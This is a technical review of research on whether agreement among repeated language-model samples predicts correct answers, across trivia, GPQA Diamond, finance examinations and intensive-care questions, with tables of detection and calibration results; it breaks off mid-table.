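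A score of 0.79 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but many wrong answers still rank above right ones. Scores were between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the method takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer, although about five samples are usually enough.

The researchers adapted the method to longer texts by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times without seeing the claim. If GPT-4's answers disagreed with each other or with the claim, the entropy was high. High entropy predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

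Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They say that the method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, makes systematic reasoning errors, or gives false answers because training rewarded them. In these cases, the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

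Their experiments nevertheless counted all wrong answers, including those the model repeated, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a large part of the errors, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, which could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That argument depends on the classifier being good. It was a simple logistic regression trained on 400 questions per dataset, and a stronger classifier might have found many errors that semantic entropy missed.

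### Agreement as a probability

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) tested whether the samples can also be used to estimate the probability that an answer is right. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 on nine datasets, which mostly involved arithmetic or short chains of reasoning.

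They compared three scores: agreement, the majority answer's lead over the runner-up, and entropy, rescaled and reversed to run from 0 for an even spread to 1 for unanimity. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, these scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.18, so they can't all be good estimates of the same probability.

To judge the scores, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every question earns 0.25. The last column of the table gives the best result from methods that don't compare samples:

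| Model | Agreement | Lead over runner-up | Entropy-based score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 (confidence stated in words) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 (confidence stated in words) |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 (P(True) with examples) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 (token probability) |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.474 (token probability) |

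The sample-based scores beat the alternatives for all these models, though for LLaMA-7B they did only slightly better than a constant score of 0.5. GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence did worse than a constant 0.5. Three to five samples already helped noticeably, and the gains levelled off after 15 to 20.

Lyu and colleagues also found signs that post-training makes agreement less trustworthy, as the theory of calibration predicts. Agreement had a worse Brier score for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B (0.216) than for the base version (0.183). For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the two other scores did slightly better than agreement. Since neither is ever higher than agreement, this could mean that agreement overstated those models' accuracy. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is responsible, but they had no pair of models that differed only in that training.

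Their finding that larger models and written-out reasoning improve calibration needs more caution, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 gets a worse score of 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated. Larger models and models that reason step by step are usually more accurate, so their Brier scores would probably improve even if their calibration stayed the same.

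OpenAI's SimpleQA, a harder benchmark, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), most of the questions were included only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 gave a false answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right.

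Accuracy rose with answer frequency in every model tested. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equaled frequency, although the model answered only 42.7% of the questions correctly in the main test. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage instead, the models consistently overstated it. The o1-preview result is encouraging because theory gives little reason to expect calibration from a model that has had extensive post-training and reasons at length before it answers.

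However, Wei and colleagues grouped answers only if their text matched, which lowers the measured frequency of answers that the model can phrase in several ways. Grouping by meaning would raise some frequencies without changing accuracy much, and o1-preview might then look overconfident.

### Wrong answers that never vary

Unlike any of these experiments, Tan and colleagues separated stable wrong answers from scattered errors, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Under their strict definition, an error is stable only if the model repeats its wrong answer from temperature 0 in all 15 extra samples drawn at temperature 0.5. Any other error counts as scattered.

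One stable error was that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake in blogs and informal articles. Another stable error was that a new moon occurs when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, an alignment that actually produces a full moon. The researchers suggest that the first error came from a misconception in the training data and the second from confusing two related concepts, but they could not confirm either explanation without access to that data.

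#### How common stable errors are

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors on both datasets, while the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

This has different consequences for different uses of agreement. Suppose a small and a large model answer 5,000 questions, with these results:

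| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right and unanimous | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Right but not unanimous | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong and scattered | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong and stable | 300 | 300 |

The large model's unanimous answers are right 93% of the time, slightly more often than the small model's (91%). But checking every answer that isn't unanimous finds only 40% of the large model's errors, compared with 70% of the small model's.

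Some of the apparent stable errors may be mistakes in the answer key or in the grading. A model that can answer a question correctly will probably give the same answer in every sample, so if the key is wrong, the researchers will record a stable error. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, even though two people independently had to agree on each answer. Faulty questions would also keep the count of stable errors from falling as models improve. However, they are unlikely to explain most of Tan and colleagues' result, because different models mostly made different stable errors, and a wrong key would tend to affect all the models.

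The count also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, more of the 15 samples would differ, and some stable errors would become scattered ones. If the share of errors that are stable grows with model size, semantic entropy's AUROC should fall as models get larger. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked equally well on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, perhaps partly because they sampled at temperature 1. Their models were also older and may have made stable errors less often.

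#### How well other detectors find them

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models: Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12B Mistral model. They made one test set in which all the wrong answers were stable errors and another in which all were scattered. The two sets matched in their numbers of right and wrong answers, so that detectors that need training would have equal amounts of data.

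One detector used the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and another was P(True). The researchers also trained probes, small neural networks that predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer is wrong. The table shows the average AUROC over the four models and two datasets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets:

| Detector | Scattered errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
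| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance on stable errors follows largely from how the researchers chose those errors. They selected wrong answers that showed no spread across samples, then tested a detector that measures spread. If the detector used the same samples and calculated entropy only from the number in each group of answers with the same meaning, every stable error would have an entropy of zero. Right answers would also have an entropy of zero if they were unanimous, and a higher entropy otherwise. The AUROC would therefore be half the share of right answers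 that were unanimous, so it could not exceed 0.5. The values slightly above 0.5 could arise if the detector drew fresh samples or took token probabilities into account.

Part of token probability's decline probably has the same cause. When a model gives the same answer in all 15 samples, it usually assigns that answer a high probability, so selecting for repeated answers also selects for high-probability ones.

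The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative because these detectors don't measure the spread of the samples, which was used to define the errors. Both were worse at detecting stable errors than scattered ones, which suggests that stable errors also resemble right answers in other respects. Still, the probes did much better than chance, so a model's hidden state contains some information about stable errors that isn't apparent from its repeated answers. Using that information requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers to train the probe. The probes were also less accurate on a dataset they had not been trained on, so a probe trained on trivia may be less accurate on expert questions. Adding a second model's hidden states improved detection, which fits the finding that models mostly make different stable errors.

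These figures also help to interpret an overall AUROC such as 0.79. AUROC is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so if a share s of the errors is stable, then:

overall AUROC = (1 − s) × AUROC on scattered errors + s × AUROC on stable errors

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 on scattered errors and 0.45 on stable ones. Its overall AUROC would be about 0.87 if a tenth of the errors were stable, 0.80 if a quarter were and 0.68 if half were. The method can therefore get a respectable overall score while failing to detect a large group of errors, and it can score much lower on a set of questions where more of the errors are stable.

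### From trivia to expert questions

The trivia experiments suggest that stable errors are not limited to difficult subjects, since models also make them on school science, where correct explanations are plentiful. But the rate of stable errors on school science may be a poor guide to the rate on expert questions, because models fail at the two kinds of question for different reasons.

A trivia question mostly tests recall. A model that doesn't know when a singer's album was certified gold has hundreds of plausible dates to choose from, so its guesses will often differ. Many expert questions require the model to choose a method and apply it. If it chooses a tempting but wrong method, it may reach the same wrong answer every time, while slips in a long calculation would make its answers vary. A model could therefore repeat the same wrong answer more or less often on expert questions than on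 trivia, depending on whether wrong methods or calculation slips are more common.

Models may also learn fewer popular misconceptions about expert subjects such as specialised chemistry, because few people write blogs about them. But a mistake in one of the few available sources may have more influence, because there are fewer correct statements to outweigh it.

SimpleQA is the best evidence here that agreement can still be informative when a model gets most questions wrong. But its questions are hard because the facts are obscure, and anyone who finds the right web page can answer them. The life-science questions in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments are closer to expert work, but they make up only one of the five datasets behind the average of 0.79, and the models that answered them are now several generations old. Tan and colleagues' largest model has 72 billion parameters and also predates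 the current generation. If the number of stable errors has stayed constant since then while scattered errors have continued to fall, most of the remaining errors on easy questions could now be stable. Newer training methods may instead have removed many of the stable errors, and a trend across nine older models is not enough to tell which has happened.

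## Repeated sampling on graduate-level science questions

Agreement has been a weaker guide to correctness on GPQA Diamond than on trivia. Most of the evidence comes from two studies from the summer of 2026. Ding audited three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, mainly to find out whether voting improves their answers.

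### Agreement in the GPT-4.1 family

Ding's data came from an assignment in a graduate computer science course. Each of the 53 participants compared two set-ups: GPT-4.1 nano against the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. Each person used 25 questions from GPQA Diamond and 25 from AIME, a school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from each set-up at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. Participants' questions and set-ups overlapped, so an average of 2.5 people ran each question under each set-up.

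Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and majority-correctness, which is zero if the two are unrelated. It was positive for all twelve combinations of set-up and benchmark but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Because an answer is either right or wrong, even a perfect ranking would score about 0.87 if half the answers were right. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and reported AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85.

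The correlations were lower on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59). Part of the gap may arise because each GPQA question has only three wrong options, which makes wrong answers more likely to match. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty.

The GPQA results for all six set-ups were as follows, with a separate row for mini in each comparison. The figures for agreement below 0.8 are approximate, because they are worked out from the rounded figures for the other results:

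| Set-up | Rank correlation | Share of results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Majority answer right at 0.8 or more | Majority answer right below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with nano | 0.30 | 67% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 77% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with chain-of-thought | 0.26 | 59% | 61% | 39% |
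| GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought | 0.38 | 59% | 72% | 38% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest mean agreement, 0.89, but its majority answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for mini on the same questions. When GPT-4.1's agreement was at least 0.8, its majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Software that automatically accepted those answers would accept nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

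High agreement was weak evidence of a right answer because GPT-4.1 was consistent on most questions, whether or not it could answer them. About 83% of its right majority answers had an agreement of at least 0.8, but so did about 71% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, high agreement therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by only about 1.2. For mini, the shares were about 76% and 47%, so the multiplier was 1.6. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4.1's agreement averaged about 0.87 even when its majority answer was wrong.

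Many of these errors also recurred when different people wrote the prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 found agreement of at least 0.8 but no more than 30% of the samples correct, although only one person ran it on some of these questions. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated GPT-4.1's answers without making them more accurate. That fits the theory of calibration, but the audit didn't include a version of the model without post-training.

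### How firm the 48% figure is

Nobody on the course recorded which version of each model they used or when they ran it. OpenAI could have changed the models between runs, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, notes that this limits how precisely one can interpret the 48%.

Ding therefore repeated the comparison between mini and GPT-4.1 using their April 2025 versions, one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had a mean agreement of 0.89, against 0.82 for mini, and both models' majority answers were right 48% of the time, so a mixture of versions is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's overconfidence. The claim that agreement is less informative for GPT-4.1 than for mini has weaker support, because the rank correlations in the rerun were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, a difference that could easily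 be chance with 48 questions.

The data also have smaller faults. Zhang and colleagues found that the recorded majority answer didn't match the counts in 30 of the 5,300 sets of samples, too few to matter much. Some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the count of confident errors. A small test with reordered options suggested that some of the agreement between samples reflected a preference for certain option letters.

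Whether the model uses chain-of-thought probably matters more. The 48% comes from GPT-4.1 without it, and few people would use a model that way for a graduate-level physics problem. Only mini was tested both with and without chain-of-thought.

### Chain-of-thought and rival scores

With chain-of-thought, mini's high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time instead of 39%. The share of results with high agreement stayed at 59%, so the improvement didn't come from a stricter standard. Mini's majority answers were right more often overall (58% instead of 52%), and high agreement also seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones better. It multiplied the odds that the majority answer was right by about 1.9, up from about 1.4. This better separation is less certain than the accuracy gain, because the rank correlation between agreement and majority-correctness rose by 0.12, with a confidence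 interval from slightly below zero to 0.27.

Ding also compared agreement with two other confidence scores, using mini's answers to 50 GPQA questions. These were the model's stated confidence, averaged over ten requests for a rating from 0 to 100, and P(True), the model's judgement of whether its answer is true. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The comparison is too small to rank the three scores, because the interval for agreement ran from 0.05 to 0.57 and the model gave a readable confidence rating on only 39 of the questions.

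Stated confidence did better in a study of reasoning models, which go through special training to write long chains of thought. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 sets of questions including GPQA Diamond. They drew ten samples per question and calculated what smaller numbers of samples would have shown. The average AUROCs on GPQA Diamond were:

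| Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | – | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two | – | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A single confidence rating from the model ranked its answers about as well as agreement between eight samples, with an eighth of the compute. Combining the two scores helped most when there were few samples. With two samples, agreement can only sort questions into those where the answers match and those where they don't. Stated confidence can then rank the questions within each group. With any number of samples, it can also rank unanimous answers, which agreement scores equally.

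These results are more favourable to agreement than Ding's, since an AUROC of 0.75 is close to the 0.79 that semantic entropy averaged on easier questions. But Del and colleagues deliberately measured only ranking, noting that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. Their results therefore don't show how often answers with 90% stated confidence, or agreement of 0.9, were right.

### How voting can hurt most questions and raise the average

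Bahuguna drew 64 samples at temperature 0.7 for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over all 64 on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Majority voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions, if the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, a model gives the right answer in 20% of its samples and the same wrong answer in the rest. On the other four, it gives the right answer in 60% of its samples. A single sample is right 36% of the time on average. With enough votes, accuracy falls from 20% to zero on the six questions and rises from 60% to 100% on the four, so the average rises to 40%.

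The loss on a four-option question is also always less than 50 points, because the right answer can't lose the vote if at least half of the samples are right. The gain can be close to 75 points, because the right answer can win with barely more than a quarter of the samples. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

The percentage of questions hurt by voting exaggerates the harm, because it counts even a question on which accuracy fell from 3% to zero. In practice, it includes almost every question where the majority answer was wrong but a few samples were right. Qwen's majority answer was wrong on 63% of the questions, so the 56.6% mostly reflects that GPQA was too hard for Qwen. Voting is still the better choice for someone who has a single question and doesn't know whether voting will help or hurt, because it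 improves average accuracy.

The result of a vote depends on whether the wrong samples agree with each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) describes a pool of 20 responses, eight of them right, and a vote over nine drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. On a four-option test, the wrong responses can spread over at most three options, and even if they split equally, the vote would be right only about 70% of the time. Researchers who record only whether each sample was right therefore can't work out afterwards how often a vote would have been right.

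Bahuguna also sorted the questions by agreement:

| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority answer right | Llama: questions | Llama: majority answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Agreement was informative for Qwen only in the top band, where about half of the majority answers were right, much as for GPT-4.1. It wasn't informative for Llama. Llama's 28.6% is 10 answers out of 35, so the small differences between its bands could be chance. Llama also did barely better than guessing, which gives 25% on four options, so it knew few answers that agreement could have helped identify.

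The study's design is stronger than most in this area, because Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and published the predictions before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting would hurt performance on at least a third of those 151 questions, and it did so on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. But the third version of the paper lists 24 corrections and disclosures, including a leak of three exploratory questions into the confirmatory set, and it withdraws the conclusions of a separate comparison of methods for choosing the number of samples. The main voting result held after these corrections.

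### Using agreement to decide how much to sample

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, a rule for telling them apart would be useful. Bahuguna calculated that using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are probably several points too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure the accuracy.

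Bahuguna tested a rule that used agreement among samples instead of the answer key. It drew eight samples and accepted their majority answer if at least six matched. Otherwise it drew 64 and took a vote. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for always voting over 64 samples. Bahuguna tried 22 settings, varying the number of initial samples and the agreement required, and none did noticeably better.

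This rule had little chance of improving accuracy. When six of eight samples match, a vote over 64 will usually give the same answer, and when fewer match, the rule takes that vote anyway. It therefore returns nearly the same answers as always voting. To avoid the harm, a rule has to recognise that the model's favourite answer is wrong, and agreement contains no direct information about that. (Nor did the probability that Qwen gave to the answer letter reveal which of its disagreeing samples to trust.)

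The rule did save computing, using an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus and found a larger saving. That rule needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and gave the same majority error, about 60% with the difficult AIME problems included. For mini with chain-of-thought, it saved 82% of the samples. Early agreement predicts the answers in later samples well, whether those answers are right or wrong, so drawing more samples adds little.

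Agreement was less useful for deciding which model should answer. Ding simulated a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap model's samples disagree. The results were:

| Policy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Pass questions on at random | 30% to 34% |
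| Pass questions on when agreement is low | 30% to 36% |
| Choose the best model with the answer key | 44% |

Ding labels these figures as GPQA results, but they are close to each model's average over GPQA and AIME and well below its accuracy on GPQA alone. Mini beat GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks, so the comparison between those two doesn't depend on the label.

Passing questions to GPT-4.1 based on agreement among sampled answers did slightly better than passing them on at random, but worse than always using mini. The main problem was that GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini, so giving it the hard questions couldn't help much. The same rule might work with an expensive model that is clearly better than the cheap one, but this experiment didn't test that.

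### Newer models and other benchmarks

Neither audit included a reasoning model in its main experiments. Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on Claude models, which reason internally. Bahuguna tried and failed to add three reasoning models through a paid service. The service didn't offer QwQ-32B. MiniMax-M2.7 reached an answer in only 65% of samples, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B never reached one within 4,096 tokens. Scoring only the finished samples would have favoured questions the models could answer quickly, so Bahuguna left them out.

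Zhang and colleagues collected new samples from five more recent open models in the Qwen and Gemma families, drawing four sets of 32 for every question in GPQA Diamond at temperature 0.7. Single samples were right between 40% and 49% of the time. The results suggest that an agreement threshold chosen for one model may be useless for another. The reported figures imply that average agreement on wrong majority answers was 0.58 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.93 for Gemma 4 31B. Flagging answers with agreement below 0.8 would therefore catch many of the Qwen model's errors but miss most of the Gemma model's, although their accuracies differ by only about five points.

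They then tested whether each model has a fixed preference among the answers to each question. They estimated that preference from three of the four sets, simulated independent samples from it, and compared the simulated agreement on wrong majorities with the agreement in the fourth set. The simulation reproduced the observed agreement almost exactly for all five models. This supports treating repeated samples as independent draws from one set of probabilities for each question, as the theory of voting does, but it doesn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer. For the GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA, perhaps because different people's prompts had shifted the preferences.

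Adding answer options may not make agreement much more informative, even though wrong answers can then spread across more options. Del and colleagues also tested their three reasoning models on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. With eight samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.79 in physics, 0.78 in chemistry and about 0.75 in biology, compared with 0.75 on GPQA Diamond. The questions also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra options. SuperGPQA, which extends the graduate-level format to many more subjects and also has up to ten options per question, would allow a larger test. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of 80 responses to each of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions from each of four model set-ups.

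There is no comparable audit for Humanity's Last Exam, where most questions need an exact answer instead of a choice among options. AIME is the closest substitute in these studies, and the stronger correlations there suggest that agreement could be more informative on exact-answer questions than on GPQA. But an exact-answer format doesn't guarantee that agreement reflects accuracy, since GPT-4.1's mean agreement on AIME was 0.46 and its majority accuracy was only 17%.

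As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large repeated-sampling audit of the current frontier models on either benchmark. The 48% error rate doesn't apply to them on GPQA Diamond. Even if all of GPT-6 Astra's seven or so errors were unanimous, about 96% of its unanimous answers would be right, provided its right answers were usually unanimous too. Seven errors are too few to measure how well agreement detects them, so a useful audit would need harder questions.

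The nearest evidence on current models comes from engineering. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models 25 solvable problems three times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 at least once, and its GPT-6 Sol solved 24. The study also included 30 versions of problems with a flaw that made them impossible. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of these in three runs, so its answer on at least six of them changed between runs. Current models can therefore still be inconsistent on specialist work, though three runs are too few to tell a stable wrong answer from one that repeated by chance.

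## Repeated testing on professional examinations

Professional examinations tend to have better answer keys than most benchmarks because an examining board or a panel of practitioners has checked them, so faulty keys should inflate the count of stable errors less. Recent models also answer most examination questions correctly. GPT-4.1 got about half of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong, whereas the best models tested on finance, intensive care and law were right more than 90% of the time. Their results give some idea of which kind of error remains when a model makes few.

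### Reworded questions in finance

The largest of these studies is *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), by researchers at the investment company Vanguard. They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who reanalysed Ding's data. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets. Two sets came from the first and second levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) examinations, and a third came from the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) examinations, which cover the analysis of price charts. The fourth set, FinQA, asks for figures calculated from financial tables, without answer options, and is not an examination.

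The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways and made three variants of each kind. They reordered the options, relabelled them, or reworded the wrong ones. They paraphrased the question, translated it, negated it, or swapped symmetric conditions. They also added true background information or irrelevant text, or changed the instructions on how to reason. One model wrote the variants and another checked them.

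Each observation compares a model's answer to the original question with its answers to the three variants of one kind. The consistency score is 1 minus the entropy of the four answers divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same). The researchers call an answer consistent if the score is at least 0.8. If four answers split three to one, the score is only 0.59, so on a multiple-choice question all four have to match. The results were:

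| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones, so consistency was informative about accuracy. Yet 1,213 of the 2,014 wrong answers (60%) were consistent.

### Error rate after filtering and share of errors that pass

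Suppose a bank automatically accepts a model's consistent answers and sends the others to an analyst. Out of 1,000 answers, 87 are wrong. The bank accepts 897 answers, of which 52 are wrong, and the analyst receives 103, of which 35 are wrong. A random sample of 103 answers would contain only about nine errors. Filtering by consistency lowers the error rate among accepted answers by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the bank still accepts most of the errors.

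Both results are possible because the consistent group is almost nine times as large as the inconsistent one. A low error rate in a large group can produce more errors than a high error rate in a small group:

share of errors that pass = share of answers accepted × error rate among accepted answers ÷ overall error rate = 0.897 × 0.058 ÷ 0.087 = 0.60

If consistency had been unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have passed. The bank could lower the 60% by accepting fewer answers. On multiple-choice questions, though, the accepted answers are already unanimous, so it can't do this by raising the threshold and would need more variants of each question or a different kind of check.

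The 5.8% figure is relevant to a customer who relies on one accepted answer, and the 60% figure to a bank that wants to know what share of its model's mistakes reach customers. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing both measures.

Consistent answers were much more reliable on the finance questions than on GPQA, mainly because the models were already right on 91% of the finance questions. About 93% of the right answers were consistent, but so were 60% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, consistency therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by only about 1.5, and 94% of the consistent answers were right. On GPQA, high agreement multiplied the odds by 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and 1.6 for GPT-4.1 mini. Inconsistency was the stronger signal on the finance questions, where it multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by more than five.

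### How stable the finance errors were

Zhang and colleagues report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant, which they take as evidence of a fixed preference for that answer. But the percentage probably reflects the mix of question formats more than how stable the errors were. The three multiple-choice sets produced 942 consistent errors and FinQA produced 271, which are exactly the numbers they count as identical and not identical. It therefore looks as if every consistent multiple-choice error counted as identical, which the scoring formula requires, and no FinQA error did. FinQA's written-out figures may have failed an exact match because of small differences in rounding or format.

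The paper also reports that the choice of threshold hardly matters, since consistent errors make up 7.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.05% at a threshold of 1. These figures are weaker support for that claim than they seem, because four multiple-choice answers can't produce a score between 0.59 and 1, so any threshold in that range selects the same multiple-choice answers.

The four question sets had similar error rates, but the share of errors that were consistent varied widely. (The error rates below are approximate, because they come from rounded figures.)

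| Question set | Answers wrong | Consistent and wrong | Share of errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 7.9% | 3.8% | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 8.9% | 5.2% | 58% |
| CMT | 9.1% | 5.4% | 60% |
| FinQA | 9.0% | 7.5% | 83% |

The FinQA result is surprising because Ding found agreement more informative on AIME, which also has no answer options, than on GPQA. One possible reason is that the model read the same wrong row of a table each time and so calculated the same wrong figure. Another is that the marking rejected correct answers because of their units or rounding, which would also look like the model repeating an error.

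Faulty answer keys could matter in the examination sets too. Zhang and colleagues took those questions from a published benchmark collection, not directly from the examining bodies. If 2% of the collection's keys were wrong and the models answered the affected questions correctly every time, the faulty keys would account for almost two fifths of the consistent errors.

The 23,170 observations also contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would. They come from only 800 questions, so each model's performance on a question appears in about 14 observations on average. The 2,014 errors may represent only about 140 separate cases in which a model failed a question. With 140 independent errors, the 60% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The paper's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats all the observations as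 independent.

Negated questions need separate treatment because their right answer differs from that of the original. A model that makes the same mistake on them may have missed the word "not" rather than made an error about finance. GPT-5.5 was consistent and wrong on 6.3% of these observations and Claude Opus 4.5 on 0.2%. Only 42 of the consistent errors come from negated questions, and at least 59% of errors would still be consistent without them.

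Asking the same question with different reasoning instructions is the closest of the ten tests to plain repeated sampling. In that test, GPT-5.5 was consistent and wrong on 4.9% of observations and Claude Opus 4.5 on 5.0%, close to the overall 5.2%. The main result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the more elaborate changes. The two models also shared more of their consistent errors than expected by chance.

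### Intensive care questions

The simplest test of self-consistency on medical questions was to ask a model the same question ten times. Workum, Volkers and colleagues did this in *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models* (*Critical Care*, 2025), using 1,181 multiple-choice questions at the level of the European Diploma in Intensive Care. The questions came from a confidential bank that physicians use to prepare for the diploma. GPT-4o answered 93.3% of them correctly. On a separate practice examination, it scored 89.0%, while 350 physicians averaged 61.9%.

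To measure consistency, the researchers chose 100 of the questions at random and put each one to five models ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least eight of its ten answers matched. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of questions:

| Model | Consistent | Consistent and wrong | Share of consistent answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 11 | 11.5% |
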